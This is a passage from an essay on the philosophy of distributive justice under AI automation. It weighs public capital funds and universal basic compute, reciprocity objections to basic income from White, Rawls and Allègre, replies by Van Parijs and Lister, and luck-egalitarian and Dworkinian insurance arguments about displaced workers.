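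A public fund is one form of what economists call universal basic capital, which gives people rights to income from capital. Growiec and colleagues compare this with a basic income funded by taxing capital. The two could give people the same amount of money, but a capital share grows automatically with the economy, while a government can let a cash payment fall behind. Capital owners would also have a reason to lobby for that. Growiec and colleagues say the plan would keep reducing inequality only if people couldn't sell their shares, because otherwise many would sell and ownership would become concentrated again. A share that its owner can't sell or give away is not property in Nozick's full sense, but something closer to a permanent right to a transfer that nobody has to earn.

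Smaller steps are also under discussion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let existing public investment accounts, which can hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. Anthropic's earlier *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected ideas from outside the company, without endorsing them all, including taxes on AI output and on computing hardware. One contributor, the tax scholar David Gamage, compares a low tax on business wealth to a management fee that owners pay for the laws protecting their capital. Senator Kelly's office argues that the companies driving AI should pay into a fund because their success depended on public foundations such as education and infrastructure. Both arguments treat the money as payment for services, so neither has to show that the owners' wealth is undeserved.

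Altman's idea of universal basic compute would give each person a share of an AI system's computing power. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants governments to treat access to AI as fundamental to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. A person could use her share to design a product or run a small business, and might deserve some of what it earned. A cheque would give her the same opportunity only if she could buy computing power with it. But if she only wanted to pay her rent, she would have to sell her share, and its price could fall. Ten server hours a month would bring in $1,000 at $100 an hour, but only $200 if data centres multiplied and the price dropped to $20. A fixed percentage of all computing power would protect her better than a fixed number of hours.

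None of the currently proposed funds comes close to replacing wages, and Prospect suggests that such a fund may be best understood as a way for AI companies to fend off regulation. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. Even Sanders's fund, at its estimated value of $7 trillion, would pay out $350 billion a year, about 3% of that. To pay people enough to live on, a fund would have to own much more than AI companies, or those companies would have to become many times more valuable.

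## The duty to contribute in return

A public fund like the one Sanders proposes would send the same cheque to a bus driver and to her neighbour, who could also drive a bus but goes surfing instead. The cheques are not a reward for work, so neither person has to deserve one. Many people would still object that the neighbour lives on what others produce and gives them nothing back.

The complaint appeals to the principle of reciprocity. Allègre (2024), in *Should parasites own a share of paradise?*, cites the World Values Survey to show how widely people accept it. On average across 79 countries, 70% of respondents agreed that work is a duty to society, and at least half agreed in all but five countries. But all 79 countries needed a great deal of human labour at the time, so the survey can't show what people would think if machines did the work.

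### White's argument

The political theorist Stuart White set out the objection to basic income in *Liberal Equality, Exploitation, and the Case for an Unconditional Basic Income* (1997) and developed his view of reciprocity in a book, *The Civic Minimum* (2003). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who willingly enjoy the economic benefits of social cooperation owe the community a productive contribution in return, if they are able to make one.
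2. A UBI large enough to live on would give everyone a share of those benefits.
3. Some people who could contribute would take the payment and contribute nothing.
4. They would be taking unfair advantage of the people who do contribute.
5. A policy that lets them do so is unjust.

White asks only that people do their bit, which he measures in hours of useful work, adjusted for how demanding the work is and for any disability. He doesn't ask them to put in as much as they take out. Under that rule, a surgeon might repay a modest income in a few weeks while a cleaner would need all year, partly because of talents that neither of them chose. In White's view, an able person owes a decent minimum of work in return for a decent minimum income. The surgeon and the cleaner can both meet this duty in full, so the argument doesn't justify the gap between their wages. It supports a different part of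 the belief in earned income, the view that an able person who refuses to work has no claim to a share.

In a fuller statement that Allègre quotes, White applies the duty only where economic institutions are otherwise "sufficiently just", including in the opportunities they give people to do productive work. Someone no employer will hire has not refused to contribute, and most adults might be in that position under near-full automation. A government could still make them apply for jobs to show that they were willing to work, but they would contribute nothing by applying for jobs that do not exist.

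### Rawls's surfers

The surfer example comes from John Rawls, who held that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society. He identified the least advantaged by an index of "primary goods" such as income and wealth. This seemed to imply that a man who surfs all day off Malibu and earns nothing is one of the least advantaged, so everyone else must support him.

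Rawls avoided this result by suggesting that the index could include leisure, in a passage reprinted in the anthology *Basic Income*, edited by Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues (2013). If the standard working day is eight hours, a worker has 16 hours of leisure and the surfer has 24. Rawls counts the eight extra hours as equal to everything in the index that the least advantaged full-time worker has. The surfer is then no worse off than that worker, so he has to support himself.

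This is plausible when the working day is long. Suppose the worst-off workers earn $24,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $12 an hour. At that rate, the surfer's extra leisure is also worth $24,000. Now suppose automation shortens the standard day, while machine output keeps the workers' income at $24,000.

| Standard working day | Surfer's extra leisure in a year | Value at $12 an hour | Gap between that value and $24,000 |
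|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2,000 hours | $24,000 | $0 |
| 4 hours | 1,000 hours | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 1 hour | 250 hours | $3,000 | $21,000 |
| No work | 0 hours | $0 | $24,000 |

Rawls could insist that the extra leisure still equals a worker's whole income, since he stipulated that equality. But with a one-hour day, he would have to value each extra hour at $96, which is hard to believe because one more free hour probably matters less to someone who already has 23. Rawls also says that if leisure goes into the index, society must make sure that opportunities for fruitful work are generally available. If AI had taken most jobs, a government that told surfers to support themselves would not meet that requirement.

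### Replies on behalf of the surfer

Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher and one of the main defenders of basic income, answered Rawls in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991). He begins with a 1971 Hawaiian law that made newcomers wait a year for welfare. The law was aimed at hippies who came for the beaches. A state senator defended it by saying there must be "no parasites in paradise", which Van Parijs thinks was unfair to the hippies.

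Van Parijs imagines two equally talented people: Crazy, who wants to work hard and earn a lot, and Lazy, who doesn't. They have equal claims to land that neither made. If Lazy lets Crazy farm his half, Crazy owes him its value, and Lazy can live on that payment without taking anything that belongs to Crazy. Van Parijs extends the argument to other assets, including scarce jobs that pay more than they would in a perfectly competitive market. He concludes that surfers take less than their share, and that people with attractive jobs, like himself, take more. His argument doesn't require praising idleness, and he would combine an unconditional income with public encouragement to work, as *Should surfers be ostracized?* (Birnbaum, 2011) discusses.

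Allègre objects that Lazy can stay idle only because Crazy works. If Crazy stopped, nobody would pay rent for the land and Lazy would have to farm it himself. In Allègre's view, owning something in common gives people a right to use it but no right to an income from it. The residents of an apartment building may all play on its tennis court, but a resident who never plays can't rent out her hours to a stranger. Likewise, Lazy may farm his half whenever he likes, but he gets nothing if he doesn't. This objection is good as long as people have to farm the land. It is weaker for a farm that robots run by themselves, because Lazy would not depend on Crazy's work, and a right to use such a farm is hardly different from a right to what it grows.

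White accepts part of Van Parijs's case. Nobody produced the land, so a share of its value isn't a benefit of cooperation and carries little or no duty to work. He reaches a similar conclusion about some machines. Suppose five people live and work on a desert island for ten years and then all die at once. Five newcomers find the machines the first group built. White thinks the newcomers may divide the machines equally, and that those who then refuse to work may keep their shares, because they are not taking advantage of anybody alive.

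In 1997, White could treat this as a minor exception because inherited wealth and natural resources would not pay for a livable income. In an automated economy, they might. If the people who built the first AI systems had died, and machines had since maintained and replaced themselves, almost all output would come from things like the island's machines. The exception would then cover nearly the whole economy, though it would cover much less in the first decades, while the builders were still alive.

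White later became more sympathetic to basic income for other reasons too. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* (2006), he finds three replies to his objection powerful when taken together. The first is the reply about inherited assets, which is that people who live on their share of those assets are not free riding. The other two are reasons why a basic income could make society fairer overall even though some recipients would behave unfairly: it also reduces other kinds of unfairness, such as the weak position of workers who must accept any job, and it may improve reciprocity on balance, for example by giving some money to people who now care for relatives unpaid. White also thinks there may be other reasons of justice for attaching conditions to the payment.

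Even if people owe something in return for their income, it may not have to be work. Segall (2005), in *Unconditional welfare benefits and the principle of reciprocity*, argues that what people owe in return depends on which theory of distributive justice is correct. For example, if justice gives everyone an equal share of common resources, a person who takes only her share and leaves the others theirs may already have done everything reciprocity requires. White needs a separate argument that the return must be labour, and Segall rejects the attempt to base that argument on a civic duty to work.

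### A duty, or a limit on what others owe

Under White's first premise, people acquire a duty by accepting benefits. Lister (2020), in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, points out that people could then escape the duty by declining the benefits. The surfer could sign away his right to a basic income and owe nothing. A banker who never expected to need a basic income could do the same, and she would then stop paying for everyone else's. A government has some reason to make people join an insurance scheme, because private unemployment insurance works badly when only those likely to lose their jobs buy it. But Lister thinks that reason would not justify the generous support for the poor that egalitarians such as White want.

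He therefore argues that the objection to basic income works only if reciprocity is also a limit on what other people owe. Suppose a storm cuts off a village where a family with a full freezer would normally have a duty to feed its neighbours. If reciprocity is a duty, a neighbour who eats the family's food must help clear the road. If it is a limit, the family has no duty to feed a neighbour who can help but won't. That neighbour gains nothing by offering to opt out, since he has no claim to give up.

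Reading reciprocity as a limit also weakens the reply about inherited assets. Whether the family cooked the food or found it in the freezer when they moved in, they can say that their duty to share depends on the neighbour's willingness to do his part. So White's island newcomers might not owe an equal share of the machines to someone who refused to help with anything. To defeat this version of the objection, automation has to change what people need from one another, not just make inherited machines more productive.

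### What a refusal costs other people

Imagine a community of 100 adults that needs 3,500 hours of work a week, or 35 hours each. If ten of them refuse to work, the other ninety have to do 38.9 hours each, nearly four hours more than their share. Now suppose AI reduces the work to 200 hours a week, or two hours each. If ten people refuse, the others each work about 13 minutes more. If the community needs no work at all, the refusals add nothing. (In a real economy, most of the burden would take the form of higher taxes or fewer goods, but it would shrink for the same reason.)

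If the duty to contribute is a duty not to burden others, full automation removes the objection to idleness. Near-full automation is less clear. If one person in ten refuses to work, everyone else's hours rise by a ninth, whether the normal week is 35 hours or two. In a two-hour week that is about 13 extra minutes each, and refusing is still unfair to the others. But the unfairness is small, so it might justify a fine but would hardly justify leaving someone without an income.

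Allègre would ask what happens if everybody refuses to work. If all 100 adults stayed at home, even a community that needed only 200 hours of work a week would get none of it done. So Allègre could say that the surfer follows a rule the surfer couldn't want everyone to follow. But the surfer's rule may be to stay at home only as long as enough others are happy to work, and everyone could follow that rule safely if there were enough volunteers. Volunteers are much easier to find when there is less to do. Ten people who enjoyed the work could do all 200 hours by working 20 hours a week each, but they could never do 3,500.

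As long as most people still need wages, refusing to work may help some workers. Widerquist (1999), in *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, argues that people who stay out of the labour market reduce competition for jobs, so employers have to pay more. Low-paid workers could then gain more from higher wages than they lost in tax. Whether they would depends partly on how many people stopped working, which experiments could test. Automation would weaken this effect, because employers will not raise a wage above the cost of a machine that does the same job.

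### Returning a benefit that costs nobody anything

White's duty comes from enjoying benefits, and people can enjoy a benefit without burdening anyone. Suppose a woman eats at a friend's house every Sunday, and a machine cooks the meal for almost nothing. She causes her friend no trouble, but he could reasonably feel taken for granted if she never thanked him or invited him back. This kind of reciprocity survives full automation, so the hours calculation doesn't refute it.

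People can owe a return only to someone, and it has to be something that person can use. They owe nothing to a machine that grows wheat. They may owe something to the engineers who built it, although those engineers may already have been paid a great deal for it. People would also still depend on one another to obey the law and keep public institutions working. White argues similarly that someone has to enforce each person's right to a share of natural resources, so people may owe part of their payment back in return for that service. Productive labour would be a poor way to repay any of these debts, since a man who sweeps streets that robots already keep clean does not benefit his neighbours.

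One large obligation would remain in any economy where people still raised children. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Optional Freedoms* (2001), compares the welfare state to an insurance contract between generations. Everyone depends on other people's care as a child, and most do so again when they are ill or old, so those who are able must provide for those who are not. Anderson uses this to criticise basic income, which she thinks would give people freedom without responsibility. Her argument is stronger than White's in an automated economy, because it doesn't depend on a shortage of goods. A surfer who has never burdened a worker still received years of care from whoever brought him up, and although he can't return all of it to them, he can look after someone else.

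If reciprocity limits what others owe, people may be able to satisfy it just by being willing to contribute. A neighbour who would help clear the road after a snowfall is willing to do his part even if it never snows. Someone who wouldn't help if the machines broke down is a harder case. Others might owe him less in principle, but a government has no good way to identify him, and everyone would have a reason to say they were willing.

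### Contributions outside paid work

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed paying people for a wider range of contributions in *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996). His participation income would have no means test, but recipients would have to be doing something useful or have a good reason not to be. It would go to employees, the self-employed, unemployed people available for work, students on approved courses, people caring for children or for elderly or disabled relatives, and volunteers in approved organisations. People who were ill, disabled or past retirement age would also qualify. Atkinson wanted the condition mainly because he thought voters would never accept a payment without one.

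The condition in Atkinson's scheme would have excluded very few people. He calculated that the scheme could have paid £18.25 a week in 1992 without raising the government's costs, or £17.75 if everyone who did not qualify changed their behaviour to qualify. The same budget could therefore have paid every adult 97% as much, so the condition would have excluded only about 3% of adults.

In *The Public Administration Case Against Participation Income* (2007), Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argue that a participation income can't accept many kinds of contribution, exclude people who make none, and also be cheap and unintrusive. Officials who took the condition seriously would have to check, for example, whether a man visits his mother every day. They could avoid this by accepting only activities that are easy to verify, such as jobs and courses, but then the scheme would be much like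 existing work requirements and would leave out most unpaid care. If they instead accepted whatever people told them, the scheme would in effect be a basic income.

Automation makes checking even less worthwhile. In the community of 100 adults, ten people who refuse a 35-hour week avoid 350 hours of work, or three and a half hours per adult in the community. When the normal week is two hours, they avoid only 20 hours, or 12 minutes per adult. If each adult spent more than 12 minutes a week on forms and inspections, enforcing the duty would take more time than the refusers owed.

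In *Reciprocity-sensitive Forms of Basic Income*, White suggests a compromise that needs less checking. He would keep conditional benefits but add an unconditional income that people could draw for only a few years of their lives, for example up to £20,000 in total and £8,000 in any one year. A society could raise these limits as it needed less labour. A share of two hours a week over a 45-year working life comes to about two and a half years of full-time work. Someone who started at 18 could therefore contribute her whole share before she was 21 and then draw an unconditional income for the rest of her life.

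### Sharing the work that remains

Much of the work left under near-full automation might be care. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, define work as activity that meets other people's needs, whether or not anyone pays for it. They expect machines to take over most functional care, such as cleaning and preparing meals, but don't think machines can provide affective care, such as listening, sympathy and love. Functional and affective care are also hard to separate. A parent talks to a baby while changing a nappy, and can talk with an older child on the drive to baseball practice.

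Vigil (2025), in *Basically intelligent*, is less sure that anything has to be left for people. An AI might do every task in a job adequately without real understanding, and Vigil uses caretaking as an example of how much a job can involve. The claim seems right for reminding a patient to take her pills, and perhaps for much of the conversation. But if an old man wants his daughter to care how he is, a machine that says the right things doesn't give him that.

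Althorpe and Finneron-Burns worry that women would do most of the remaining work while men enjoyed their free time. They cite research in which men tended to use parental leave to learn new skills or look for better jobs. They also cite families in which the mother was the only earner, where fathers did 19 hours of childcare a week and mothers did 21 on top of their jobs. The finding about parental leave may not carry over to an economy with few careers to pursue. The childcare figures are more worrying, since those fathers did less even though they had more time.

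Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest making everyone do a fair share of care work, as in the Care Corps proposed by the philosopher Elizabeth Brake or the civilian service proposed by Cécile Fabre. People could care for their own families or for strangers. This would restrict their choice of occupation, but Althorpe and Finneron-Burns reply that it would coerce only those who wanted to leave the work to others. They also hope that children who saw men and women caring equally would grow up expecting to do the same, so that less coercion would be needed over time.

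They concede that some conscripts might be bad at caring or have no interest in it. This is a serious problem for their proposal, since they think machines can't replace carers because good care needs real empathy. A government can make a young man spend Tuesday afternoons in a nursing home, but it can't make him fond of the residents. If he only brings them their lunch, a robot could do the same job. Compulsory service would work better for duties that don't depend on affection, such as serving on a jury or helping after a flood.

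Paying carers is another way to share the burden. Suppose all 100 adults receive $30,000 a year, and 20 of them do the 200 hours of weekly care, ten hours each. A supplement of $25 an hour would give each carer an extra $13,000 a year and cost each of the other 80 people $3,250. The surfer would contribute money instead of time, and the carers would have chosen the work. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns could answer that women might still do most of it, because their families expected them to, and might accept too little for it. A generous supplement would reduce that unfairness without removing it. Paying carers still seems better than sending unwilling ones to people who need affection, at least for care outside the family.

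### Owners who do not work

Like a surfer, someone who inherits $2 million in AI shares can live without working, since shares that pay 3% a year would bring in $60,000. Widerquist objects that modern societies apply the rule "work or starve" only to people without enough property. He thinks reciprocity requires a government to apply the same rules to everyone, and he describes four ways to do this. A government could tax away all income from natural resources and inherited wealth, so that their owners had to work too. It could also give everybody enough land to live on, make owners do 40 hours of community service a week, or pay everyone an unconditional income. He prefers the last because he thinks the others are impractical or too harsh.

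White can reply that the idle heir already violates his principle by enjoying the benefits of cooperation and contributing nothing. That would be a reason to tax the heir or put him to work, but it wouldn't follow that the surfer should have an income too. Allègre finds it odd to answer the complaint that some people live on rents by letting everyone do so. Widerquist's argument is more persuasive against governments that demand work from benefit claimants and nothing from heirs. Those governments can't defend the difference by appealing to a duty that applies to everyone able to work.

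Widerquist distinguishes managing property from owning it. A woman who decides what her factory will make is working, but an heir who pays a manager to decide and only collects the profits is not. The heir might say that he contributes by letting other people use his machines. But if merely allowing others to use something counts as a contribution, then people without property contribute too, because they leave others in control of land and resources they might have claimed. In *Who Exploits who?* (2006), Widerquist adds that White asks people to give something back for the benefits they receive but pays little attention to compensating people who lost other options against their will.

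Gijs van Donselaar, a critic of basic income whose ideas Widerquist discusses in the same article, proposes a stricter test. By his definition, one person exploits another if the first is better off, and the second worse off, than each would have been without the other. Suppose an heir owns a loom that he never uses and rents it to a weaver. The heir exploits the weaver, because without the heir, the weaver could have used the loom for free, and without the weaver, the heir would have had to do his own weaving. Van Donselaar uses the idea against people like Lazy, who collect rent on land they don't want to farm, but it also applies to idle owners. Widerquist objects that most of van Donselaar's conclusions depend on examples with only two people and very specific preferences.

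Under full automation, neither the heir nor the surfer would exploit anyone in this sense. If two people share the output of a machine that runs by itself, each would have more without the other, so neither gains from the other's existence. An heir who kept the whole output would not be living off anyone's labour either.

Reading reciprocity as a limit on what others owe gives a different result. Lister applies the limit to duties of assistance and fair sharing, but one could extend it to the duty to respect other people's property. Suppose an heir owns machines that could feed a city and wants its residents to leave the machines alone. That is a heavy burden on residents who own nothing and can't find work, and he gives them nothing in return. A surfer who accepts an equal share, and is content for everyone else to have one, asks for no more than he offers. The heir could answer, with Nozick,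 that he owns his property whether or not he gives anything back, but then he can't object to the surfer's income on the ground that the surfer gives nothing back.

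## Choice, luck and the value of a person's skills

Luck egalitarians object to inequalities only when they come from unchosen luck, so they care more about whether the heir and the surfer chose their situations than about whether either contributes anything. In their view, the surfer can't complain that he has less than a bus driver, because he chose to surf. But since the heir didn't choose his parents, he can't justify having more than both of them.

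### Income that follows ambition

Ronald Dworkin gave the first luck egalitarian account in two articles in 1981, although Brouwer and Kloeg's *Luck egalitarianism* (2025) notes that he later rejected the label. In his view, people's incomes should reflect their ambitions, such as how much they want to work, but not their endowments, such as the talents they were born with. Conservatives had long complained that egalitarians would make hard workers support lazy ones, and Dworkin's view avoids this objection. G. A. Cohen credited him with making personal choice and responsibility, until then the best weapon of right-wing opponents of equality, part of the case for equality. Richard Arneson's *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) describes the aim as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own.

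Dworkin wants to equalise resources, Arneson opportunities for wellbeing, and Cohen something in between that he calls access to advantage. If a translator loved her work and AI took it over, Arneson would count her unhappiness directly, while Dworkin would ask how much she would have paid to insure against losing the work.

Suppose twin brothers can each earn $20 an hour. One works 40 hours a week and makes $800, while the other works 20 hours and makes $400. A woman with a gift for mathematics also works 40 hours, but she earns $60 an hour and makes $2,400. The gap between the twins comes from choice, so the twin who works more may keep his extra $400. The $1,600 gap between him and the mathematician comes mostly from talent. If a government could pool the $3,600 and pay all three the same rate for the 100 hours they work in total, the rate would be $36 an hour. The mathematician and the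 twin who works more would get $1,440 each, and the other twin would get $720.

Luck egalitarianism therefore supports the weaker version of the claim that income should be earned, since it allows people who choose to work more to have more. But most differences in hourly pay are unjust on this view, except those that make up for training or unpleasant work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* notes that effort and talent are hard to separate in practice. A mathematician, for example, may work 40 hours partly because she is good at her job and enjoys it. A more radical worry is that all our choices have causes we didn't choose. If that meant nobody was responsible for anything, every inequality would be a matter of luck, and most philosophers think luck egalitarians would then have to favour equal incomes for all. Most luck egalitarians accept that people are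 responsible for at least some of their choices.

### Training as a translator in 2015 and in 2025

Dworkin distinguished between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is the outcome of a deliberate gamble, in which a person accepts a risk that she "should have anticipated and might have declined". Brute luck is the outcome of any other risk, such as a falling meteorite. Most luck egalitarians want governments to compensate people for bad brute luck but not for bad option luck.

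A hypothetical student starts training as a translator in 2015. Free translation websites already exist, but they make so many mistakes that a careful person could expect businesses to keep paying professionals. Ten years later, AI cuts her pay from $40 an hour to $8. Although she chose her profession, she didn't choose this fall in pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of misfortune "bad price luck". Its example is a woman who learns to love long drives when petrol is cheap and can't foresee that the price will soar.

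Dworkin's test requires a particular risk that the person should have seen coming, so knowing that any skill can lose its value is not enough to make learning one a gamble. Everybody knows that cars crash, but a pedestrian whom a car hits on the pavement has not lost a gamble. Dworkin also thought that people who turn down insurance against bad brute luck are gambling. That doesn't apply to the student of 2015, because no ordinary insurer would have sold her a policy against a fall in the price of translation.

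A student who started in 2025 could watch a chatbot translate a contract in seconds, so she should have anticipated the risk. Whether she could have declined it depends on her alternatives. The encyclopedia describes a farmer who must choose between a 75% chance of losing his crop to cold and a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. If he picks the first and the crop freezes, his loss is mostly brute luck, because he would probably have lost it anyway.

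Suppose AI had a 75% chance of destroying the value of the student's skills as a translator, and a 70% chance in any other career open to her. Choosing another career would have lowered her risk by only five of the 75 percentage points. By this rough measure, her choice accounts for one fifteenth of her loss, or about $2 of the $32 an hour. If she could have become an electrician with a risk of 15%, her choice would account for 60 of the 75 points, or about $26 an hour. How much of the 2025 student's loss comes from her choice therefore depends less on what she knew about translation than on whether a safer career was open to her.

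Luck egalitarians also disagree about what makes a person responsible. Brouwer and Kloeg describe a motorcyclist who rides recklessly and has an accident that would have happened even if he had ridden carefully. Those who base responsibility on choice think he should bear the cost, while those who base it on control disagree because he could not have prevented the accident. If AI eventually took over every occupation, the student of 2025 would be in his position. The control-based answer seems fairer here, since a more careful choice would not have saved her career.

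Even if a student is responsible for her choice of career, how much she should lose by it is a separate question. Some luck egalitarians think people should bear all the consequences of their gambles. Others think they should bear only the consequences they deserve, or only those it would be best for society to let them bear. This disagreement matters a lot for career choices because a student who ignores warnings about AI may lose a little income if progress stalls, or all of it if progress continues, and she has no influence over which happens.

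### When everyone makes the same choice

If every adult who looks for a job paying $60,000 finds one, a person who decides not to look gives up $60,000. But if 100 equally qualified people apply for the only such job, one gets it and 99 get nothing. All 100 made the same choice, so choice explains none of the gap between the winner and the others. A person who never applied has given up only a one-in-a-hundred chance at the job, worth about $600. His choice might justify his having $600 less than the applicants get on average, but it can't justify his having $60,000 less than the winner.

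Near-full automation would put most people in the position of these applicants. Luck egalitarians could keep their principle, but it would justify far fewer inequalities. Under full automation, production would require no human work, so differences in income could hardly reflect choices about working.

The compensation account of desert would then permit equal incomes without requiring them. Luck egalitarians go further, treating equality as the starting point and asking people to justify departures from it. But the philosopher Susan Hurley denied that the aim of removing luck could justify that starting point. Suppose a shipwreck leaves one person on a fertile island and another on a barren one. Their inequality is a matter of luck, but if both had landed on fertile islands, their equality would have been a matter of luck too. Luck egalitarians therefore need a separate reason to value equality.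 Much of the debate about today's economy concerns which departures from equality choice can justify. In an automated economy, choice would justify few departures, so the luck egalitarian case for equality would depend almost entirely on that separate reason.

### Buying AI shares at the right moment

People could still choose whether to save and what to invest in. Suppose a dentist puts $10,000 of savings into AI shares, which rise to $100,000. Her brother has the same savings but buys government bonds, which grow to $12,000. A waiter would buy the same AI shares, but he has no savings because his wages barely cover his rent.

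Brouwer and Kloeg use the changing value of a share as their example of option luck, and that describes the $88,000 gap between the dentist and her brother. Both could have taken the risk, and her brother preferred safety. Dworkin would let the gap stand, since people who choose a safer life give up the chance of a large gain. The gap between the dentist and the waiter is different because the waiter never had the money to take the gamble. If he had no savings because of low pay that he couldn't have avoided, most of that gap is brute luck.

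A tax on the dentist's gains is therefore easier to defend if it helps the waiter than if it helps her brother. A government could also act earlier by giving every young adult $10,000 to invest. Later differences would then be closer to option luck, but some people would still have to sell their shares to pay for food. Widerquist explains that Van Parijs counts as brute luck any risk that people have no choice but to take.

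Some philosophers think even the brother has a claim. The dentist chose to gamble, but she was not responsible for the price going up rather than down. Shlomi Segall calls this view all-luck egalitarianism. Peter Vallentyne takes a middle position. He thinks a government may, but need not, tax winners to compensate losers, and should do so only if the policy improves people's initial prospects and everyone knows the rules in advance. On his view, the dentist could object to a new tax that helped her brother at her expense if the government announced it after she had bought her shares. The waiter would still have a claim, because that claim comes from having had no chance to take part.

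### Dworkin's imaginary insurance

No government could work out how much of every person's income comes from luck. Dworkin instead asked what insurance people would have bought if everyone had a fair chance to buy it. He imagined a community where wealth is fairly distributed and everyone is under forty, the age after which a disabling disease strikes people at random. If everyone can buy insurance on the same terms, some will buy a lot and others none. In his view, those who later fall ill without insurance have no complaint of injustice, because they had the same opportunity as everybody else.

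Real insurance markets are not like this, since poor people can afford less cover and insurers charge more to people at higher risk. Parr (2022), in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, sets out the conditions that would make the market fair:

- Everyone has the same amount of money to spend on insurance.
- Every insurer offers everyone the same policies at the same prices, in terms they can understand.
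- People know the average risk but not their own.
- Buyers and insurers know almost exactly what each policy would cost and achieve.

The government then tries to give people at least what they would have had in such a market, using taxes as the premiums. It can't find out what each person would have bought, so one option is to provide the cover that the average buyer would have chosen. A man who cares little about having a job may then pay for cover he would never have bought. Parr admits that this is not ideal but sees no obviously better method.

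Suppose 100 people each earn $40,000 and want insurance that pays them $30,000 a year if they lose their work. If ten lose their work, the payments total $300,000, and the other 90 owe about $3,300 each. If 90 lose their work, the payments total $2.7 million, and the remaining ten owe $270,000 each, far more than they earn. So under near-full automation, wages alone could not pay for the insurance.

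In the imaginary market, however, people would not know whether they would own the machines or lose their jobs to them, so they would have good reason to agree to premiums on profits as well as wages. If automation doubled the group's total income to $8 million, the same $2.7 million would be about a third of it. This reasoning gives luck egalitarians an argument for taxing the owners of AI that doesn't depend on measuring what the owners contributed.

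### Retraining or cash

Parr applies Dworkin's method to unemployment caused by automation. He wants a policy that doesn't assume a working life is better than a life of leisure or unpaid care, because reasonable people disagree about that and he thinks a government should not take sides. He also finds that Rawls's principle of helping the least advantaged gives too little guidance. A government choosing between retraining and higher benefits has to weigh better access to responsible jobs against more income, and Rawls doesn't explain how.

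Under the insurance method, the answer depends on what people want. Most people work mainly for money, so they would first insure their income. But Parr thinks nearly everyone also values other things about work, such as using a difficult skill, seeing colleagues and winning customers' approval. Unemployment benefits replace none of these. He therefore expects most people to choose insurance that also pays for retraining, along with economic policies that create jobs for those who retrain. In a footnote, he adds that a basic income would probably be popular too, partly because people could spend it on training.

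He doesn't expect many people to choose a tax that slows automation, even though it would protect their current jobs. The premium for that protection would include giving up all the cheaper goods and more pleasant work that faster automation would have brought. He makes an exception for automation that is far faster than it was when he wrote. His proposals are only a minimum, and he thinks the importance of self-respect may justify doing more.

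Parr's case for retraining depends on whether there are jobs to train for. Suppose a course costs $20,000 and gives a displaced worker a 70% chance of a job paying $30,000 a year. On average, it brings in $21,000 in the first year alone. If automation reduces the chance to 5%, the average falls to $1,500, and most workers would prefer the $20,000 in cash. Parr also expected automation to hit low- and medium-skilled workers hardest. AI can now do a good deal of skilled office work, so it is harder to tell which skills will stay in demand long enough to repay the cost of learning them.

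A government could create jobs itself, but the average buyer would want such a job only if it offered the things that Parr thinks people value in work. A job that exists only to keep someone busy might not offer them. Parr's method would then favour cash, with no change in its principles.

### Crazy, Lazy and the value of a job

Van Parijs argues for cash more directly. In his example of Crazy and Lazy, Crazy farms Lazy's half of the land and owes him the rent it would bring in a competitive market. If Crazy and others like him would pay 30 a week for the field, Lazy should get 30, even if he would have left it unused. Gijs van Donselaar's *In Company of the Funny Sunny Surfer off Malibu* classes this payment as compensation for a loss rather than a reward for contributing.

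Van Parijs uses the term external assets for resources such as land, natural resources and inherited wealth, which no living person produced. The idea that everyone should share the income from such assets dates back to at least 1797. Allègre describes a pamphlet from that year in which Thomas Spence proposed that each parish should own its land and housing, use part of the rents for public expenses and divide the rest, about two thirds, equally among the inhabitants. That might have been enough in a farming economy, but Van Parijs concluded that such assets would not pay for an adequate basic income today, so he counted scarce jobs as external assets too.

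Van Parijs argues that many employers pay more than it takes to fill a job, because well-paid workers are more loyal and try harder. More people therefore want these jobs than can have them, and those who hold them have an asset that others would like to share. He measures the job rent as the difference between what a job pays, including its other advantages, and the lower amount it would pay if everyone who wanted such work at the going rate could find it.

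Suppose there are four jobs and ten people who could do them equally well. Each job pays 100, but each person would do it for as little as 60, so each job carries a rent of 40. The rents total 160, or 16 for each of the ten people. If the government taxes each worker 40 and pays everyone 16, the workers end up with 76 and the others with 16. The workers need 60 to make the job worthwhile, so they also come out 16 ahead, and nobody has any reason to envy anybody else.

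White accepts that jobs are external assets to some extent, but he thinks they differ in an important way from a field, which can earn rent without its owner working. A job yields nothing unless somebody does it. The 160 exists only because four people work every day, so White thinks that anyone who takes a share should also be willing to work.

The ten people could meet White's condition by taking turns. Each would do two fifths of a full-time job, earning 40 for work they would have done for 24, and so gain the same 16. This would also suit Allègre, since everyone would use the shared asset rather than live off it. But if one of the ten is Lazy, who would not do the job for less than 120, his turn would be worthless to him, while a cash scheme would still give him 16.

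According to a critical article published by BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, the social policy scholar David Piachaud thinks Van Parijs's argument fails because it ignores this difference between people who can't find work and people who don't want it. The philosopher Andrew Williams agrees with Van Parijs that justice requires a basic income, but argues that if the basic aim is to eliminate envy, jobs should not count among the assets to be shared. Lazy's case is a useful test of that claim because he doesn't envy a worker who earns 100.

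Van Parijs can answer that Lazy doesn't want to farm his field either. Staying away from the jobs also benefits the others. If Lazy got nothing, the other nine would share the 160 and have almost 18 each, so the 16 they pay him equals what they gain from his absence. No worker is worse off than in a market without rents, which would pay 60 rather than 76. This is a good reply to the charge that Lazy exploits the workers, but it doesn't fully answer White, since Lazy still does none of the work. Birnbaum (2012), in *Jobs as Gifts*, gives a qualified defence of treating job rents as resources to which everyone has an equal claim, and notes that Van Parijs's case for the highest sustainable basic income depends heavily on doing so.

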